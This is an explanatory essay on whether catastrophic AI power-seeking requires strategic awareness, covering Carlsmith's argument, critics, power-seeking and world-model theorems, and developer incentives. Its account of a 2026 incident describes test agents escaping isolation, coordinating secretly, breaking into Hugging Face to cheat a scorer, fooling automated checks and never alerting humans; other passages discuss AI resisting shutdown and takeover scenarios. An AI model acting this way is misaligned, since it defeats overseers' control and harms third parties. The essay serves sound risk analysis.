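# Does catastrophic AI power-seeking require strategic awareness, and can useful AI be built without it?

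## What strategic awareness means and where it enters the argument

An AI system has strategic awareness if its plans draw on a reasonably accurate understanding of the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the physical world. The term is used in the study of catastrophic risk from AI, and its standard definition comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) wrote for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report examines the argument that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about a similar idea, "big-picture strategic awareness".

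Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military or business strategy, and persuasion. It need not match humans at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. The second is agentic planning, which means the system uses models of the world to make and carry out plans that serve its objectives. The third is strategic awareness, which means those models are broad and informed enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and maintaining various forms of power. Carlsmith calls a system with all three an APS system, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

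Strategic awareness comes in degrees, so Carlsmith offers a rough test. A strategically aware planner has models that would let it answer two questions about as well as a human can. One is what difference extra computing power would make to it, and the other is how an attempt to prevent people from shutting it down would turn out. In 2021 he judged that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, fails this test because it models only the board. He thought self-driving cars fail too, since they seemed to combine a sparse long-range route map with short-range predictions of traffic, though he said he had not looked into this.

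His verdict on systems like GPT-3, an early large language model, depends on the requirement that a strategically aware system use its models of the world to generate its plans. However sophisticated those models are, a system is not strategically aware if its knowledge of power plays no part in choosing what it does. Writing a plan on request is not enough either, because a system that produces an excellent business plan, but not in order to promote its own objectives, is not an agentic planner.

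Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the report, proposed a simpler definition in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He suggested defining an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith did not adopt this definition because it would include oracle-like systems, which can generate plans without using that ability to pursue anything, and he wanted to exclude them.

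### Strategic awareness and situational awareness

Much of the experimental literature studies a related property, situational awareness. *Taken out of context* (2023) defines a model as situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. Neither strategic nor situational awareness implies consciousness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes situational awareness in terms of behavioural tests, and *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) defines awareness in artificial systems as the ability to process, store and use information in the service of goal-directed action.

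A system can have some situational awareness without showing any strategic awareness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives an early example from 2022, when a user asked GPT-3.5 for the source code at its own web address and the model invented code that called a large language model much like itself. The model's answer drew on a fact about itself, but the episode involved no plan, let alone one that took account of power. In *Trilemma* (2026), an experiment with agents built on seven open-weight models, each agent acted for one person in a shared scenario. An automated judge flagged 140 of 350 agent seats for voicing a clear or ambiguous suspicion that they were in a test. That suspicion is a form of situational awareness, but it doesn't show whether the same agents could work out what more computing power would do for them.

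An imagined system illustrates the reverse case. Suppose an agent that runs a company's servers correctly predicts that more machines would speed up its work and that revoking the administrators' passwords would keep it running. It takes both facts into account when it plans, but it cannot tell a test on copied servers from work on the real ones. This agent satisfies both of Carlsmith's questions but does not meet the definition in *Taken out of context*. The two concepts still overlap, because the agent needs some model of itself as something humans can switch off.

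Other definitions of situational awareness are closer to strategic awareness. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's definition, quoted in LessWrong's *Situational Awareness*, includes understanding one's position relative to other actors "who may have power over you", and how one's actions affect them. This covers most of what strategic awareness requires, except using that knowledge in planning, so it matters which definition an experiment uses. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) calls situational awareness a plausible precondition for successful misaligned power-seeking, in which flaws in an AI's objectives lead it to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. But the experiments it cites mostly measured something narrower. One team found in 2022 that its models lacked some basic facts about themselves and their training; in 2023, another team's model answered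 85 per cent of the same questions correctly. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model has strategic awareness. The narrower property is also hard to measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated one 2025 study of situational awareness insufficient in construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure.

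### What counts as an agent

Strategic awareness is a property of planners, so its definition depends on what a planner is. Carlsmith's example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The person uses a picture of how actions lead to outcomes to choose actions whose outcomes score well on some criteria. To count as a planner, an AI system must do something close enough to this to justify predicting its behaviour as if it planned the same way, but it need not run any particular algorithm.

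This standard is permissive. The system's objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant, it need not maximise anything, and it may be assembled from parts that do not plan. AlphaGo qualifies as an agentic planner although it lacks strategic awareness. Thermostats and forest fires do not qualify, even if they reliably bring about a certain result. Carlsmith was undecided about GPT-3, because a network that predicts text might or might not do something like planning internally, and its outputs may not show whether it does.

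*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), by a group mostly at the AI company DeepMind, gives a more formal definition. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Its smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way on ice. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter cuts the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn of the change, going left becomes the better choice, with probability 0.70. A mouse that then switches to going left has shown that its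 choice depended on the consequences.

The formal method generalises this experiment. Every variable in a causal model (the mouse's choice, its position, its reward) gets a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Experimenters alter the mechanism of the position or the reward and check whether the decision rule changes in response. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe fails this test because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat also fails because it would carry on as before if its heater started to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers, taken together, pass because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room.

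The two standards lead to different conclusions about a network whose weights no longer change. Kenton and colleagues hold that a policy learned by trial and error is generally not an agent once training has ended. They count the training process as the agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Garfinkel doubted that a simple network with frozen weights could plan at all. Carlsmith replied that such a network could consider the likely results of several actions and choose between them, and that this is the kind of planning that matters.

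Suppose a language model is asked for a business plan. By Carlsmith's standard, the plan's content does little to settle whether the model is an agentic planner. The model is one if the best way to predict its output is to suppose that it chose the words for what they would bring about, but not if it is only producing the sort of text that fits the request, however shrewdly the plan explains how to dominate a market. Kenton and colleagues' definition instead suggests testing whether the model writes a different plan when the plan's consequences change, for example when the owner does the opposite of whatever it recommends. A model that is no longer being trained and isn't told about the change will not, so the agent is at most the model together with its training. If someone explains the change in the prompt and the model rewrites the plan so that the business still succeeds, the answer is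 less clear, because the definition counts humans as agents for making this same kind of informed adjustment. If the model runs the business and revises its actions as results come in, it looks like an agent on both accounts, and whether it has strategic awareness becomes a serious question.

Proposals for safer AI often use an older classification from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-range objectives in the world. A tool is software that does not pursue goals, though Bostrom warned that a powerful enough tool might behave like an agent. These categories mostly describe the job humans give a system, whereas Carlsmith's properties concern how it arrives at its outputs. An oracle can therefore have or lack those properties,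 and Carlsmith says that systems which can only answer questions may count as agents.

### The six premises

Carlsmith's case for concern has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The table gives his 2021 credences beside those of two outside reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Their comments appear in Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021).

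| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways with very large effects, on the order of $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 90% |
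| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | 0.00002% | 30% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He regards estimates made by multiplying probabilities in this way as lower bounds, partly because systems that don't meet the APS definition might also seek power.

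Strategic awareness is part of the first premise's definition of the systems in question, but it matters most in the second and third premises. The second requires that developers have reason to build systems with strategic awareness, not just capable ones. Carlsmith gives this premise 80 per cent, mainly because planning and strategic awareness are useful. Most of the remaining 20 per cent reflects the possibility that collections of specialised systems, or networks that do not plan in the relevant sense, will do the work instead. Replacing his 80 per cent with Thorstad's 20, and leaving everything else unchanged, lowers Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5 per cent to about 1.3.

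In the third premise, strategic awareness links a faulty objective to power-seeking. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI in charge of an electrical grid that, during certain storms, sends electricity to one town and neglects another. This behaviour is harmful and unintended, but the system is not trying to gain or keep power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted efforts to take the grid away from it. Carlsmith expects a system to seek power by default if it is planning in pursuit of a problematic objective, power would promote that objective, and the models it plans with enable it to recognise this. The last condition is strategic awareness. This expectation is his version of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means.

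Carlsmith presents it as an empirical claim that could turn out false of the systems people actually build. Garfinkel argued this point with the example of a human couch potato, who makes plans and understands power but mostly stays in to play video games. Carlsmith agreed that the couch potato is a strategically aware planner, but replied that the same person would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. An aware agent's behavior depends on its goals and on how easily it can gain power. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith later listed goals and incentives as prerequisites separate from the capacity to plan.

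Thorstad and Lifland disagreed sharply about the second premise, giving it credences of 20 and 90 per cent, but both found strategic awareness unclear. Thorstad asked how far it has to extend and wanted more clarity about agentic planning too, while Lifland wanted a better account of what strategic awareness is. Their complaint is fair, because "about as well as humans can" could describe an agent that understands who controls its computing budget, or one that understands how governments and armies would respond to a bid for control. The weaker reading makes the second premise easy to accept, since almost any capable office assistant would benefit from that much understanding, but the fifth premise seems to require something closer to the stronger reading. Carlsmith wrote that he had tried to build the prediction of power-seeking into his definitions, but that it might not follow from weak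 enough versions of the concepts, so an argument could shift unnoticed from a weaker sense to a stronger one.

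## Whether an AI must understand power in order to seek it

Carlsmith limits his claim about instrumental convergence to APS systems, because a planner can take the usefulness of power into account only if its model of the world represents that usefulness. Suppose the AI in his electrical-grid example has a model that covers only cables, demand and weather. It could leave one town short of electricity in every storm for years without trying to get more computers or resist removal, because none of the plans it can evaluate includes those steps.

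Carlsmith regards the town's outage as a limited harm, because the engineers can see it and can take the controller offline without resistance. He compares such failures to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up. A controller that copies itself to other machines before the engineers arrive does work against them, and he thinks this makes it a threat on a different scale. He accepts that a grid AI could understand power well and still never consider plans that involve seeking it, but he suspects that training a system to overlook something so useful would be "a delicate dance".

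The claim that an AI must understand power in order to seek it is partly true by definition. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* counts an AI as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help bring about a takeover. An AI that cannot make this prediction therefore cannot try to take over, whatever it ends up controlling. It remains open whether an AI could acquire dangerous power without making the prediction.

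Carlsmith's 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* divides the conditions more finely. Strategic awareness, previously a main property, becomes part of a requirement that the AI consider "rogue options", plans that involve gaining or keeping power in unintended ways. The AI needs to know enough about the world to recognise routes to power and what the power would be good for. It also has to consider those routes, and an informed AI might not, just as a sociopath without guilt might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour. Other conditions, unrelated to awareness, are that the AI follows through on its plans and cares about some outcome for long enough to acquire power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to break into extra computers, however much they would help.

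The essay's main addition is the condition that seeking power must look better to the AI than its best alternative. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who has an even chance of getting away with stealing $10 million from her company. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how she feels about lying and stealing, how much she fears arrest and how much she likes her job. He says his earlier work left this condition too vague. In the new account, the AI must still understand power in order to seek it, but that understanding explains much less on its own.

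### Learning to seek power by trial and error

Garfinkel disputed the necessity claim in his answers to Open Philanthropy. He pointed out that a chess program that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen without needing to plan. Losing the queen tends to lose games, so training gradually weeds out the moves that lead to it. He argued that learning from experience can, in principle, produce any behaviour that planning can. If instrumental convergence predicts what planners will do, it should predict much the same of learners.

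In another example, from 2019, the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but rewarded neither team for handling objects. As Carlsmith recounts, the hiders learned to barricade their room with blocks, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. In another version, the hiders locked down every box and ramp before the seekers could reach them. The hiders had little direct use for the ramps, but controlling them kept the seekers from using them. Carlsmith is unsure how much planning to attribute to these AIs, but they didn't need a general idea of what resources are for.

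So an AI can seek resources without strategic awareness. But the chess program and the hiders could fail repeatedly without consequences, and Garfinkel acknowledged that this matters. He imagined a Bond villain who has to learn to take over the world the way people learn to ride a bicycle. The villain would make many clumsy, visible attempts, and somebody would stop him long before he became good at it. If he could plan, he could work through his mistakes in his head, where nobody would see them. Garfinkel therefore thought planning was dangerous mainly because a system could work out a harmful strategy inside a model that its developers cannot read. Carlsmith replied that trial and error can also teach a system to plan, after which it may plan things that training never rewarded.

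Awareness thus matters most when an AI seeks power in a way it has not practised in training. An AI without awareness could still learn to seek power from training that looks harmless. For example, an agent that learns in thousands of simulated offices to hold on to budgets and access rights might do the same in a real one, where more depends on them. Carlsmith sketches an argument of this kind that doesn't rely on planning or awareness: if a system reliably brings about a certain outcome in many complex situations, and its behaviour extends to a new situation in which power would promote that outcome, we should expect it to seek power there. He finds the argument more convincing when the system is also a planner.

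An AI might also learn to seek power by imitation. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that survival and control help achieve almost any goal, so training by reward can lead a model to seek them without anyone asking it to. He adds that both are pervasive themes in the human writing that language models learn to imitate. A model could therefore resist replacement because characters in its training text do, without calculating what it would gain by surviving. Such imitation would be a poor basis for a sustained campaign against competent opponents, but it might be enough to start a conflict.

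### What the power-seeking theorems assume

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis. As Thorstad explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), they treat power as an agent's ability to reach valuable states in the future, and they aim to show that keeping options open contributes to an agent's power under most reward functions, the rules that assign a value to each state.

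An agent faces two buttons. One shuts it down, which is a single outcome, S. The other keeps it running and lets it choose among three further outcomes, A, B and C. The agent receives only the reward attached to the outcome it ends up with. Now draw the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so each has a probability of 1/4. An optimal agent stays on whenever the best outcome is A, B or C, which gives

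P(staying on is optimal) = 3/4.

With n outcomes behind the second button, the probability is n/(n + 1), so 99 outcomes give 99 per cent. The agent has no concept of power and no wish to survive. It only picks the largest number it can reach, which is more likely to be behind the button with more outcomes. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" may be a less misleading name for this than "power-seeking".

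Calling an agent "optimal", however, assumes that its choices fit the real consequences of its actions. Suppose instead that the agent's model leaves out the effect of shutdown, so it expects to be able to choose among A, B and C whichever button it presses. Both buttons then have the same predicted value, the largest of the three rewards, so the agent has no preference for staying on. If it chooses between them by tossing a coin, it stays on half the time.

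If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mistake lowers the agent's expected reward from the optimal 4/5 to 5/8, since the coin-tosser expects 3/4 when it stays on and 1/2 when it does not. A training process that tried both buttons many times would correct this, even if the agent had no model at all, and would settle on staying on in three out of four draws of the rewards. The result therefore requires the consequences of shutdown to affect the agent's choices, through either a model or past feedback, but it doesn't require the agent itself to understand shutdown. When an agent first meets a new kind of shutdown, it has no feedback about it and must rely on a model or on whatever habits carry over.

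In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later noted two gaps between the theorems and real systems. Agents cannot observe the whole of the real world, and trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They extended the result to other ways of making decisions, provided that changing a parameter can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes.

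Garfinkel's toy car shows a further limit of the theorems. The car can leave its engine off, which allows only one future, or turn it on and choose among many speeds. By the theorems' logic, almost all reward functions favour turning it on. Yet if people give the car negative feedback whenever it does, it will quickly learn to leave the engine off. Finer speed settings add many more futures but don't make this harder to learn. In the button example, going from three outcomes to 300 raises the probability that a random reward favours avoiding shutdown from 75 to 99.7 per cent, but developers do not draw rewards at random and can deliberately reward shutdown. Garfinkel conceded that his car was about the simplest case imaginable and that planning might change the result. Even so, a count of reward functions is weak evidence about the ones developers will actually produce.

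### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one: that power helps agents achieve a wide range of goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but he finds that the usual arguments support only the first. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes a similar distinction from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, between the claim that power is useful for many goals and the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it.

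Thorstad also argues that an AI with slightly wrong goals would not necessarily seek power. An AI that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but has no reason to overthrow anyone. Its goals would have to be wrong in a particular way, such as giving far too little weight to human disempowerment. To suggest that language models are not like this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is thin evidence, because it shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but not how an agent behaves when a bad plan emerges one step at a time.

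Carlsmith's 2025 essay helps to locate the disagreement by distinguishing cases where an AI could easily take over from cases where success is uncertain. An AI that could take over very easily and by many different routes would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a route that avoided its scruples, so even a slight advantage from taking over might be enough. If success is uncertain, the AI's other motives and alternatives matter a great deal, and Thorstad's objection is much stronger. Carlsmith thinks classic arguments about AI risk concentrated on the easy case and neglected the rest. An AI in the easy case must still recognize that it is in one, which takes a far better understanding of governments, companies and other AIs than the grid controller would need to resist removal.

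### Losing power that no AI sought

Humans might also lose power without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces that contribution, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs, even if each replacement looks sensible to whoever makes it. Garfinkel raised a related case with Carlsmith, in which digital copies of human minds come to run the world. Carlsmith answered that a takeover through voluntary trade, which most people would reject on reflection, was an edge case for his definition of disempowerment and might well matter in practice. More directly, a person who already wants power can use a very capable AI that has no strategic awareness and supply all of that awareness themselves.

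Carlsmith replies to worries about AI that doesn't seek power by arguing that its harm is easier to contain. Such a system can do damage only with the power it already has, and it won't try to keep that power when people move to stop it. This is convincing for a single grid controller, but less so when people have handed over a great deal of power in advance, or when those who profit from the system defend it. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the public may notice the problem but no longer have the leverage to fix it. Carlsmith also mentions pathogens and computer viruses, which spread without the relevant kind of agency, as closer comparisons than nuclear contamination. His reply holds only if somebody is able and willing to correct the system. These points limit how much safety we could gain by building AI without strategic awareness, though they don't show that an AI can seek power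 without understanding it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from the non-profit Redwood Research study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

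The agents' motive seems to have been a good test score. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. An AI classifier sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing several motives per agent. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The agents had already worked out the answers that the test asked for, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they got them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

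The agents sought power in an ordinary sense, since they gained access and control that nobody had given them. The investigation's seven questions did not include whether the agents had strategic awareness, but the records contain some relevant evidence. One agent reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its peers. Another hoped that control of Hugging Face's systems would let the group replace the test programs with easier ones. A third considered keeping a method to itself, partly in case someone fixed the flaw. This fits a weak reading of strategic awareness, because the agents planned with a model of what access would gain them and, in the third case, how they might lose it.

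There is much less evidence of the stronger kind. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. The investigators found many attempts to fool automated checks but only rare and weak signs of an intention to deceive people, though they could not rule out stronger cases. Nothing they reported suggests a plan for lasting power over humans. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

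The incident is also evidence against treating moral understanding as a safeguard. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". There were exceptions. One agent vetoed another's proposal to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, at most six showed an agent considering whether to alert a human, and no agent did. Still, this behaviour falls far short of the degree of power-seeking that Thorstad asks defenders of the argument to establish.

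It also shows that a correction can be short-lived. Earlier agents had used an internal OpenAI system to leave one another messages. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some evaluations and replaced the system, which erased the messages. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and by the following afternoon new agents were communicating again. Most stopped on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

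## Why developers may build strategically aware AI anyway

If an understanding of power makes AI more dangerous, developers have a reason to leave it out. But most reviewers of Carlsmith's report thought the incentives to build APS systems would be strong once they became feasible. Thorstad was the exception, putting the probability at 20 per cent. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, put it at 50 per cent, Garfinkel gave the same 80 per cent as Carlsmith, and Lifland and another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave 90. In May 2023 the company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and their combined answer was also 90 per cent. But they put the probability that all six premises were true at 1 per cent, because they doubted the later ones.

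Apart from Thorstad, every reviewer who gave a figure gave one between 50 and 90 per cent. Replacing Carlsmith's 80 per cent with 50 or 90 changes his 2021 total to about 3.2 or 5.8 per cent respectively, so the choice between them matters less than several of the other premises.

Some of this agreement may come from how broadly Carlsmith uses "incentive". If flammable wood is the only cheap material for tables, then in his sense carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay more for fireproof ones. A reviewer could therefore answer 90 per cent without believing that any customer wants an AI that understands power. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect an incentive to build AI with planning and awareness. They make AI more useful, which he gives the most weight, they may come with the most efficient way of building it, and they may appear even if nobody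 aims for them.

He also lists reasons developers might not build such AI. Translating a text or classifying a protein does not seem to require planning or awareness, and most valuable work may turn out not to require them either. Developers might also avoid these properties because of the danger, or because an AI that had them might deserve moral concern.

### Usefulness

Planning helps when a system must achieve a particular result in an unfamiliar setting with few chances to practise. Carlsmith points out that much human work is like this, from launching a product to running an experiment. He describes strategic awareness as close to a basic understanding of what is going on, which a system needs to deal with people and notice its options. Anyone who wants AI to help with business, military or political strategy will want it to recognise sources of power and know how to use them.

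Garfinkel's view that learning can in principle replace planning also applies here. In a comment on Garfinkel's answers to Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith replied that some tasks allow no practice, such as arriving on a new planet and working out how to build a car from its strange materials before a deadline. The two differ little in practice, because Garfinkel accepts that real experience is often too scarce for a system to do without planning. But the example supports the need for planning much better than the need for awareness of power over people, since building the car requires an understanding of metals and engines, and the planet may be uninhabited.

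Carlsmith is cautious about his own argument. People have often claimed that AI will need the same abilities humans use for a task, and he thinks such claims have a poor record. The self-driving cars he knew of, for instance, had little of the broad understanding of the world that one might have expected driving to require.

Carlsmith considers how a company might automate its chief executive's long-term planning with separate programs. One predicts a plan's effect on earnings, another proposes plans that the first rates highly, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks. None of these programs need be trying to raise earnings, but together they make a system that plans with strategic awareness. People could do some of these jobs and so keep a check on the programs that do the rest. He expects pressure to replace those people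 as the software gets faster and they slow it down.

### From tools to agents

That pressure is half of Gwern Branwen's case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay argues against the hope that people can get the benefits of powerful AI from tools, which supply information for others to act on. Holden Karnofsky, who later co-founded Open Philanthropy, had offered Google Maps as an example of such a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. Gwern replies that people care less about getting good directions than about reaching their destination without having to drive.

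The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step in a process limits how much faster the whole can become. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions. The human share of the time also grows as the software improves. Suppose an AI drafts a contract in nine hours and a lawyer checks it in one, which is 10 per cent of the total time. If a better AI drafts it in nine minutes, the lawyer's check takes up 87 per cent.

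Removing human overseers also carries risks. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Gwern's explanation is that a high-speed trading firm can't stay profitable if many humans have to check its trades. In some fields, human overseers eventually stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, human judgement once improved on the program's choices, but from around 2007 human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

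Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and when to consult outside software will learn more from the same resources. Clinical trials show the same advantage, since a trial that can stop once the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed design requires. Gwern adds that an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

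This argument covers a very limited kind of agency. Gwern counts a neural network's attention mechanism, which sets how much each part of the input influences the output, as a form of action. A network can do that, and a trial can stop early, without any model of human institutions. But Gwern sees no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its surroundings, and expects a system to do better when it can model and control more of the layers between them. A system that decides how much computation to use on each question already has part of the answer to Carlsmith's test question about access to more computing power, though it need not know who owns the computers or how to get more of them.

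Companies have followed the incentives that Gwern describes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. But users mostly want someone else to do a job for them. A personal agent that pays bills and books travel needs strategic awareness only on the weak reading, for example to know that an expired password would lock it out of the bank account. Its owner would gain nothing if it also understood how to survive a government's attempt to shut it down. Armies, political campaigns and large companies are more likely to want that sort of understanding, since they already pay people to think about rivals and would want a system that does it better.

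### What general training supplies

Developers' training methods may teach a system far more than its job requires. Carlsmith notes that the best way to automate many tasks, especially those with little training data, may be to build one system with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt it to each task. Developers commonly build that understanding by training on huge amounts of internet text, which covers coups, office politics, computer security and how AI companies test and replace their models. Carlsmith thinks this method is badly suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation.

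Training can give an AI system knowledge that its task doesn't require. For example, developers could train a system to prove theorems using only formal mathematics and a proof checker, without any information about people. If they use a general language model instead, its training will also cover what a shutdown is and who might order one. Such a model's success at mathematics is therefore weak evidence that hard intellectual work requires strategic awareness. But if general models are the cheapest way to get proofs, developers will end up with that knowledge in their systems whether or not the proofs depend on it.

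Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that this was the main justification he found compelling. His summary of the report gives the example of an autonomous weapon, which must predict how people will react and which actions will kill them. It would be hard to give the weapon those abilities without also enabling it to predict that a dead overseer could not switch it off. He was less sure that awareness is unavoidable where engineers design the planning process themselves, but he still expected avoiding it to be very difficult.

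### The world-model theorem

General competence may require some of the knowledge involved in strategic awareness. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved mathematically that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where each action's results have fixed probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. It is given a goal of up to n sub-goals and chooses its actions without randomness. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

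The proof extracts the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.2. The agent must press it 100 times, and can succeed either by seeing the door open at most k times or by seeing it open more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of the two. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 5 and "at most k" when k is 50. The point at which it switches, somewhere near 20, reveals the probability that its behaviour takes for granted. Repeating this for each action in each state recovers a model of the whole environment from the agent's choices alone. If p is a true probability and p̂ the estimate, then

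|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.063 for goals with 101 sub-goals and 0.02 for goals with 1,001, so agents need a more accurate model to pursue longer goals. This bound does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, because they can act optimally without their choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

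Some of the theorem's assumptions are not essential. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Santiago Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, though for agents that choose partly at random it holds only if their failure rate is below one half.

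The theorem has a more serious gap for strategic awareness, however. It assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it excludes permanent shutdown, the event that an aware agent would have most reason to avoid. Its error bound is also too loose for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, then with δ = 0.2 and 101 sub-goals the permitted error is 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent may behave as if the event were impossible. A chance to escape human control could easily be that rare.

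The model may also be narrow. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" ambiguous and stresses that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. AlphaGo could have an excellent one that covers only the board. Richens and colleagues also say they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, as Carlsmith's definition requires. The theorem is most relevant to agents whose goals depend on people. An agent that can reliably get budgets approved, and keep projects alive when managers change, has probably learned in some form how people grant and withdraw resources. That is a reasonable extension of the theorem, but a real company meets few of its conditions.

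### Awareness as a byproduct

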